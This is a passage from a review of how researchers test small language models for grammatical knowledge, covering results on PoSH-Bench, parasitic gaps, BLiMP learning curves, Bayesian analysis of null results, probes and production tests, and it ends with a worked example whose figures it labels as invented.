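Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, built PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 minimal pairs for four phenomena that linguists have used to argue for inborn knowledge of grammar:

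- Question formation: "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" against "Did the man who the boy see will leave?"
- Islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Binding, which governs words such as "herself": "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself".
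- Contraction of "want to": "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The models were GPT-2 networks, LSTMs and 5-gram models trained on 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words, with three seeds for each neural network. In the training sets of up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech or subtitles, and the rest was simple writing. All the words in the test pairs were common in both this text and Wikipedia.

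| System and phenomenon | 10 million | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 network, islands | 67.9% | 78.9% | 76.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 network, binding | 53.4% | 57.3% | 62.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-2 network, "wanna" | 64.9% | 61.5% | 75.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-2 network, questions | 55.0% | 53.3% | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| LSTM, questions | 53.5% | 50.3% | 48.2% | 45.1% |
| 5-gram model, questions | 51.5% | 52.7% | 50.1% | 57.5% |

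Some contrasts that were weak at 10 million words improved at 100 million: binding rose by almost 20 points and "wanna" by 27. Question formation stayed weak and fell slightly. The two sizes aren't perfectly comparable, because Yang and colleagues used a smaller network for 10 million words, and more than half of the 100-million-word text was written language.

Models trained on much more text score above chance on the question pairs. The original GPT-2, which learned from 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%. GPT-5.4 scored between 96.8% and 99.8% on the three kinds of question when asked which sentence was grammatical. There is also some evidence that models trained on only 10 million words can improve on the pairs when they get help with sentence structure. Yang and colleagues trained one such network to attend to words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure, and it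 did better on question formation than the standard network.

Yang and colleagues also removed the sentences that could serve as direct evidence for the right rule. For questions, these made up about 0.2% of the text. Models trained on 10 million words scored 55.7% on questions without these sentences and 55.0% with them. Yang and colleagues report that 55.7% is significantly above chance and conclude that transformers can learn rules based on sentence structure from indirect evidence alone.

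This conclusion is weak for questions. A 5-gram model trained on the same filtered text scored 60.7%, although it uses only a few words of context. The significance test also treats the pairs as independent, but they come from a small number of templates, and one result suggests that many of them can change together. With 50 million words, the 5-gram model scored 74.6% on "wanna" after the filtering and 5.8% without it, although the filter did not target "wanna" sentences. Unless one of these figures is a mistake, a small change in the training text reversed the result on most of the 500 pairs.

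Averaging causes a similar problem in binding. At 30 million words, the GPT-2 network scored 74.9% on pairs such as the one about the boy and the girl, but 39.7% on pairs such as "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself" against the same sentence with "herself". It did well on the first kind of pair and got most of the second kind wrong, perhaps because "girl" made "herself" more likely. The average of 57.3% obscures this difference and looks like a small amount of knowledge.

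The type of text matters too. In Yang and colleagues' tests on questions, GPT-2 networks trained on Wikipedia scored 59% to 61%, above those trained on child-oriented text at every size. Yang and colleagues nevertheless state that child-oriented text gave better results than Wikipedia on questions, as well as on binding and "wanna". It did help on "wanna", where the network trained on 100 million words of it scored 92.1%, while the original GPT-2 scored 43.6% despite having far more training data. They attribute this to how rarely people write "wanna", which occurs in about one in 9,000 Wikipedia sentences.

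Children also find these questions difficult at first. In a 1987 experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children produce such questions. The younger group, aged about three to four and a half, got 38% right, and the older group, aged up to almost six, got 80%. Producing a question is harder than choosing between two, so these figures aren't a direct baseline. But the younger group's score means that a model trained on as much language as a three-year-old has heard need not score close to 100% to resemble a child.

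### Parasitic gaps

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tested even rarer constructions. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", there is an empty place, or gap, after "with", where "who" belongs. A gap is normally impossible inside the subject of a clause, so this sentence is ungrammatical:

"I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon."

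Removing "you" makes the sentence acceptable by creating a second gap after "annoy". Linguists call the gap inside the subject parasitic because it depends on the other one. In a related pattern called across-the-board movement, both halves of a phrase joined by "and" must have a gap, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon".

To test this, Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities of "soon" and "you" after "annoy" in seven models. These ranged from the CHILDES networks of Yedetore and colleagues to GPT-3, trained on 114 billion tokens, and GPT-J, trained on 402 billion. In a first check with one sentence pair for each construction, all seven gave the ungrammatical version a higher probability. More training data therefore did not solve the problem for these models, although all of them could handle simple gaps such as the one after "with".

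Lan and colleagues then used templates to produce 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. Bazin and colleagues list these accuracies for the two networks trained on CHILDES:

| Network | Parasitic gaps | Across-the-board movement |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 31% | 69% |
| LSTM | 49% | 21% |

Only the 49% score is near the 50% expected by chance, although Bazin and colleagues describe these networks as hardly above chance. The transformer and the LSTM learned from the same text but made opposite choices on many of the across-the-board sentences. A score of 21% on thousands of items is too low to come from guessing and suggests a strong preference, perhaps for an object after verbs like "annoy", whatever came earlier in the sentence.

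Lan and colleagues argued that a model might have learned the construction but have such a strong general preference for an object that the knowledge did not show. They adjusted the comparison to allow for this preference and still found no sign that the models had learned the pattern adequately.

Lan and colleagues also retrained one of the models after adding examples of both constructions to its training text, and its performance improved considerably. This shows that the network could improve and that the test could detect it. They tentatively conclude that the ordinary text contained too little evidence for a learner without a bias towards the right rule. The retraining supports the claim that this network needed more examples, but an unbiased learner with a different design might make better use of the same text, as ELC-BERT did on BLiMP.

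### Learning curves for single paradigms

A score at the end of training doesn't show whether a model was still improving, had stopped improving or had got worse. For this reason, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, tested four small Llama networks 19 times each during training, with ten of the tests in the first tenth. Each network was trained on one pass through 10 million or 100 million words of BabyLM text. The final BLiMP averages were between 64% and 71%, compared with 51% for an untrained network.

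They sorted the curves for the 67 paradigms by shape, partly by eye, and did the same for six Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Shape of the curve | Small Llama networks | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Rises quickly, then levels off | 33% | 46% |
| Flat at first, then rises suddenly | 12% | 13% |
| Dips, then recovers | 12% | 4% |
| Stays level throughout | 15% | 15% |
| Ends lower than before, or never settles | 27% | 22% |

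About one curve in eight for the small networks was flat at first and then rose suddenly. A researcher who tested the model before the rise would see no sign that it was about to learn the contrast. In the smallest Pythia model, almost half of the curves had this shape, and the rise came only after far more text than the Llama networks had seen. The point at which scores on a paradigm start to improve therefore depends on the network and the training text as well as the grammar.

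More than a quarter of the small networks' learning curves ended lower than they had been earlier in training or never settled. Scores on almost all the paradigms that test words like "ever" were highest near the end of training. But scores on one paradigm, where the sentence needs "only" to permit such a word, peaked in the first tenth of training and then declined. Bunzeck and Zarrieß point out that BabyBERTa's scores on some Zorro contrasts, including islands, also fell after an early peak.

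Many of the small networks' curves stayed well below 50%, so the networks consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence. For subject–verb agreement, binding and sentences with gaps, some pairs of paradigms testing the same phenomenon moved in opposite directions, almost as mirror images. A growing preference for one form of a verb would produce this pattern, and averaging the two paradigms would hide it.

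A high, stable curve can also be misleading. Accuracy on one binding paradigm was almost perfect from the earliest tests onwards. Its grammatical sentences contain words such as "her", and its ungrammatical ones contain words such as "herself". In a large collection of web text, "her" is about 27 times as common as "herself", so a network could choose correctly from word frequency alone.

Some of the irregular curves may be due to luck in training, since Bunzeck and Zarrieß followed only one run of each Llama network. Scores on a single contrast can vary between runs of the same design on the same text. Yedetore and colleagues trained ten such runs, and most scored above 90% on one contrast, while another could score near 50%.

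## How to choose between absent knowledge and an insensitive test

A model may score near 50% because it has not learned the contrast, or because the test cannot detect what it has learned. To tell which, researchers need to know how often the test detects the knowledge in models that have it.

### The case for each explanation

The argument for absent knowledge is that a minimal pair only requires a model to assign probabilities, as it did throughout training. If both strings use words that were common in its training data and it still scores at chance, then whatever it has stored about the contrast doesn't affect its predictions even in this simple case. A learner could not use such knowledge to understand or produce a sentence. Anyone who claims that the model has hidden knowledge should also be able to name some behavior that would reveal it, because otherwise no result could count against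 the claim.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, argue that a failure shows that one particular model, in one learning setting, is not a good model of human cognition. They accept that a related model might be. Their argument can hold even if the test is insensitive, because people pass the same test. Lavechin and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend testing STELA with clean voices.

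A chance-level score may come from an insensitive test, because failure at any one step can hide what a model knows. To use its knowledge of agreement on a spoken sentence, a model must also turn the audio into consistent units, find the words, recognize the noun and keep track of it until the verb. Suppose each of the four steps works half the time, independently of the others, and the model guesses whenever one fails. All four would work on about 6% of the pairs (0.5⁴), so a model with perfect knowledge of agreement would score only about 53%.

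### How much a null result shows

Bayes' rule makes this argument exact. A null result is a score that does not differ significantly from chance. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the knowledge. Let s be the test's sensitivity, which is the probability of a significant result if the model has the knowledge, and let α be the probability of a significant result if it does not. Then

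P(knowledge | null) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

Suppose a model is as likely to have the knowledge as not, and the test has a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 30%. After a null result, the probability that the knowledge is there is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or 42%, down only slightly from 50%. With a sensitivity of 95%, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), or 5%. The table gives this probability for other starting points.

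| Sensitivity | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 42% | 75% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

A test's sensitivity depends on the number of pairs, the voices, the words and the scoring method. Adding pairs does not help if the model cannot process the voice that reads them. Sensitivity also depends on how much knowledge the researcher wants to detect, since a test that nearly always detects a large vocabulary may miss a small one.

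Several weak tests can together make a strong one if they miss knowledge for unrelated reasons. Null results from five independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 30%, would lower the probability that the model has the knowledge from 50% to 18%. If all five tests use the same synthetic voices, the last four may add almost no evidence.

### Whether successes mean more than failures

Warstadt and Bowman (2022) argue in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* that a model's successes are more meaningful than its failures. They want to know whether children need a particular advantage, such as an inborn bias or a certain kind of sentence, to learn a rule. Their method is to train a model without that advantage and see whether it learns the rule.

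One of Warstadt and Bowman's examples is the sentence "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", which nests clauses three levels deep. A researcher removes all such sentences from the training text and tests whether the model still prefers "lives" to "live". If it does, and it has no advantages that children lack, children probably don't need those sentences either. If it does not, the cause may be the missing sentences or the model's lack of experience with the things words refer to, such as girls and lawyers. Warstadt and Bowman assume that such experience can only help a learner.

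They also acknowledge that if a model had every advantage a child has and still failed, the failure would probably apply to children as well. But that model would need senses, prosody and people to interact with, and models with fewer advantages than a child are much easier to build. Their preference for successes therefore rests on what researchers can build. When a model with fewer advantages fails, they recommend giving it some of the ones it lacks, such as sensory input or interaction, and testing it again.

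Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that this reasoning "requires faith in the evaluation". If a model can pass by using a shortcut, as their hand-written rules did on many paradigms, a success is inconclusive too. They add that their three-word model did about as well as BabyBERTa on LI-Adger, so by Warstadt and Bowman's argument it would be an equally suitable model of language acquisition. This second point is weaker because both models fell well short of people on that set, so neither had much of a success to interpret.

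Kodner and colleagues raise the same objection, but not independently, since Jordan Kodner is an author of both papers. They cite a multiple-choice test in which models answered questions about pictures, with four options per question. Models that saw only the options scored 52.9%, when guessing would give 25%. With the picture and question included, they scored 65.7%, so most of their success probably came from patterns in the options.

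Bayes' rule shows what each kind of flaw does to the evidence. In the table, the odds are again even before the test.

| Test | Probability of knowledge after a success | Probability of knowledge after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 95%, false positives 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Sensitivity 95%, false positives 40% because of shortcuts | 70% | 8% |
| Sensitivity 30%, false positives 5% | 86% | 42% |

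Shortcuts mainly weaken successes, and low sensitivity mainly weakens null results. Neither kind of result is more informative in general.

The two sides are also discussing different inferences. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt the inference from a score to what the model has learned, while Warstadt and Bowman are mostly concerned with the inference from the model to children. A near-chance score is evidence about children only if both inferences hold.

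Wilcox and colleagues think that text with the words already separated gives models too small an advantage over children to undermine a success on grammar tests. BabySLM's controls make this doubtful for models trained on child-scale data, because the LSTM did clearly better on syntax with written words than with phonemes.

### Task demands

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, but they can't yet talk, so a test that required speech would not detect this knowledge. Developmental psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands also hide what language models can do, and whether weaker models are affected more.

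Hu and Frank used 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, they compared the probabilities of two sentences (low demands) or asked the model which sentence was more grammatical (high demands). They used a similar contrast for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared choosing an answer with producing one. Except in word prediction, where they compared log-probabilities, they measured the demand gap from the accuracy a of each method:

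gap = log [a_low / (1 − a_low)] − log [a_high / (1 − a_high)]

For example, a small model that scores 80% with low demands and 55% with high demands has a gap of 1.2. A larger model that scores 90% and 85% has a gap of 0.5.

The gap shrank significantly with model size for word prediction, grammar and one of the two kinds of reasoning, though the grammar result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.046). In the Pythia models, however, the gap changed little with size on several of the tests. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during training on word prediction and one kind of reasoning, and the low-demand method revealed both abilities earlier in training.

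These results are a good reason not to test child-scale models by asking them questions in words. They give little reason to blame the test for a near-chance score on minimal pairs, because comparing probabilities is already the low-demand method. The results also come from models trained on far more than child-scale data; even the Pythia models had learned from 207 billion tokens.

Minimal pairs may still contain their own demands, which Hu and Frank informally define as challenges unrelated to the ability under test. In arithmetic, larger numbers make the problem itself harder, whereas turning the sum into a story adds a demand. By this definition, an unfamiliar voice or a rare noun would be a demand in a test of agreement. Hu and Frank did not study such cases, so a researcher who blames one for a low score has to show that removing it raises the score.

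### From one model to its data

Even a convincing failure shows only that one model has not learned the rule, which is a much weaker claim than saying the data cannot teach it. One genuine success by any learner on the same data would refute the stronger claim, but repeated failures would not prove it, because an untried design might still succeed. Bazin and colleagues make this distinction and do not take the BabyLM results as proof that learning syntax without language-specific biases is impossible.

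What can be learned from a data set also depends on the type of network. Kodner and colleagues describe an experiment in which several types were trained on a small data set that fitted two rules equally well, one based on hierarchical structure and one on linear order. Transformers and LSTMs with attention (a mechanism for looking back at earlier input) inferred the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks and LSTMs without attention inferred the linear one. If the experiment had included only the last two, the hierarchical rule might have seemed impossible to learn from that data.

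The stronger claim becomes more plausible if several unrelated model designs fail on the same data, the test has detected the rule in other models, and the same designs succeed once researchers add the missing examples to the training data. Lan and colleagues met the last condition for one network by adding sentences with parasitic gaps to its training text.

### An order for the checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and the first four need little new training. An early check can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if a bug turns out to have caused the score, there is no need to retrain a model to explain it.

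1. Count the ties, and score an untrained network and an n-gram model on the same pairs.
2. Calculate an interval that allows for shared words, voices and seeds, and check that it is narrow enough to settle the question.
3. Look at each paradigm and each voice separately. If high and low scores are canceling out, the next task is to find the cue the model follows.
4. Check that the test words occur in the training data, then rescore the pairs whose words occur often. If accuracy is clearly higher on those pairs, rare words were hiding some of what the model had learned.
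5. Run a positive control that resembles the model under test as closely as possible. For a speech model, the control should also hear the items as speech.
6. Try an easier contrast that needs the same knowledge, such as agreement between a noun and the verb right after it. If the model passes, the format works, and its failure on the harder contrast means more.
7. Train the same design on several amounts of data. A rising curve, like the one for EWoK with synthetic dialogue, shows that the test can respond, but not that the model trained on less data had the knowledge.
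8. Use a second method that does not depend on comparing the same two strings.

### Reading a model's internal states

One possible second method is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read some property from a network's internal states. To test for syntax, they can use the number of links between two words in the sentence's grammatical tree, d. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the network's vectors for the two words, the probe learns a matrix B such that

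‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

The researchers then build a tree from the predicted distances and count how many of the true links it contains.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether such probes predict scores on minimal pairs. They applied three kinds of syntax probe to 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and compared the results with accuracy on BLiMP. No probe significantly predicted overall accuracy, and the best explained about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models.

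Among the individual phenomena, only agreement between words like "himself" and their antecedents showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result because the results of a control probe unrelated to syntax correlated strongly with accuracy on BLiMP's irregular verb forms. They had trained this probe to recover how similar two words are in an older model of word meaning.

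In hard paradigms, where one link should matter most, such as the link from subject to verb, whether the probe found that link matched whether the model chose the right sentence only 40% to 60% of the time, while two unrelated coin flips would match 50% of the time.

A successful probe can't overturn a near-chance score by itself, because it may show that information is present in the network but not that the network uses it to predict words. The probe also learns from labeled examples, so some of its success may come from its own training. Researchers should at least run the same probe on an untrained network and add a control probe for an unrelated property. Probes might be more informative for child-scale models, whose scores range from chance to over 80%, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test any.

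### What models produce

A second method is to let the model finish a sentence. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, trained the same Llama design on five 10-million-word corpora. They gave each model 100 sentence beginnings, half from children's own speech and half from educational web pages, and collected three completions of each. Another language model, which agreed closely with experts, judged whether each result was acceptable.

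| Training text | Acceptable, children's beginnings | Acceptable, web beginnings | BLiMP | Zorro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-directed speech from CHILDES | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| BabyLM corpus | 80.9% | 37.5% | 67.4% | 81.0% |
| Educational web text | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| Web sentences of up to six words | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 68.7% |
| TinyDialogues | 91.4% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 68.8% |

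The model trained on child-directed speech produced acceptable sentences about twice as often as the one trained on ordinary web text, but scored lower on both sets of minimal pairs. The difference in production had appeared by a tenth of the way through training, when the child-directed speech model completed "I like to play with my" with "toys" and the web text model completed it with "be a few of the world".

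Familiar style cannot fully explain the child-directed model's advantage, because that model also did better on the web beginnings. Sentence length explains part of it, since short completions leave less room for mistakes. With web beginnings, the model trained on short web sentences came within 6 points of the child-directed model, a gap that could be due to chance. Memorized phrases may also have helped, since Bunzeck and Zarrieß removed beginnings that were frequent in the training text but did not control for shorter phrases inside them.

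The study shows that minimal pairs can miss large differences between models. It does not show that a model can have the knowledge and still score near chance, because all five models scored above chance on the pairs. Hu and Frank classify production as the more demanding task, so a model that fails on both production and pairs may still have some of the knowledge. Acceptable completions from a model that scores at chance on the pairs would be more informative, if they were not memorized.

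### A worked case

Suppose a network like STELA learns from 300 hours of speech in home recordings, then scores 51.2% on BabySLM's word pairs and 50.4% on its sentence pairs. These scores and the results below are invented.

The first four checks reveal no problems. There are no ties, and an untrained network scores 50.3% and 49.8% on the two tests. The 95% interval, which accounts for shared words, voices and seeds, is ±2.5 points for words and ±3.5 for sentences. No voice or grammatical phenomenon stands out, and accuracy is no higher for frequent words than for rare ones.

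For the word pairs, the researchers need a control that certainly learned words from noisy speech. They train the same design on audiobooks with added household noise and echo, and stop when it scores 60% on word pairs with the same noise, so that the control's knowledge stays close to the smallest amount they hope to detect. They train ten networks this way, each with a different seed, and test them on the ordinary word pairs, which have clean voices. They also run the remaining checks on the home-trained model. The table shows two possible results.

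| Check | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Control networks, ordinary word pairs | 59% on average, 10 of 10 above chance | 51% on average, 1 of 10 above chance |
| Home-trained model, word pairs with noise added | 50.8% | 57.5% |
| Home-trained model, only long and frequent words, noise added | 51% | 63% |
| Same design after 75, 150 and 300 hours, noise added | 50%, 51%, 51% | 51%, 54%, 57.5% |
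| Probe that identifies which of 50 words was spoken, trained and untrained network | 9% and 9% | 24% and 9% |

In outcome A, the test detected word knowledge in all ten controls. If its sensitivity were below 74%, this would happen less than one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ = 0.049). At a sensitivity of 74%, the null result lowers the probability that word knowledge is present from 50% to 21%, and the other checks lower it further.

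In outcome B, the test detected the knowledge in one control out of ten. With a sensitivity of 10%, the null result lowers the probability that the model has the knowledge only from 50% to 49%. The home-trained model also scored clearly above chance once the test items sounded more like its training data, though that score may still reflect knowledge of common sound sequences rather than whole words.

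The sentence pairs remain inconclusive whichever outcome occurs. A phoneme model trained on this much speech would score about 57%. A speech model that had learned half as much would average 53.5%, and with an interval of ±3.5 points, its score would differ significantly from chance only half the time. After a null result, there would still be a 34% probability that the speech model had learned half as much as the phoneme model.

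Outcome A would justify this sentence in a paper:

After training on 300 hours of home recordings, the network showed no sign of having learned word forms. The same test detected such learning in all ten control networks trained in similar noise. The grammar test was too insensitive to support a conclusion.

Outcome B would justify a different one:

The network scored 51.2% on clean voices, but this is not evidence that it learned nothing about word forms. The test failed to detect such learning in nine of ten control networks, and the network scored 57.5% when the items contained household noise. The grammar test was too insensitive to support a conclusion.

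After outcome A, the researchers would still have to try other network designs on the same recordings before claiming that 300 hours of home recordings cannot teach a network words. They would start with BERT, because it did better than an LSTM on sWUGGY.
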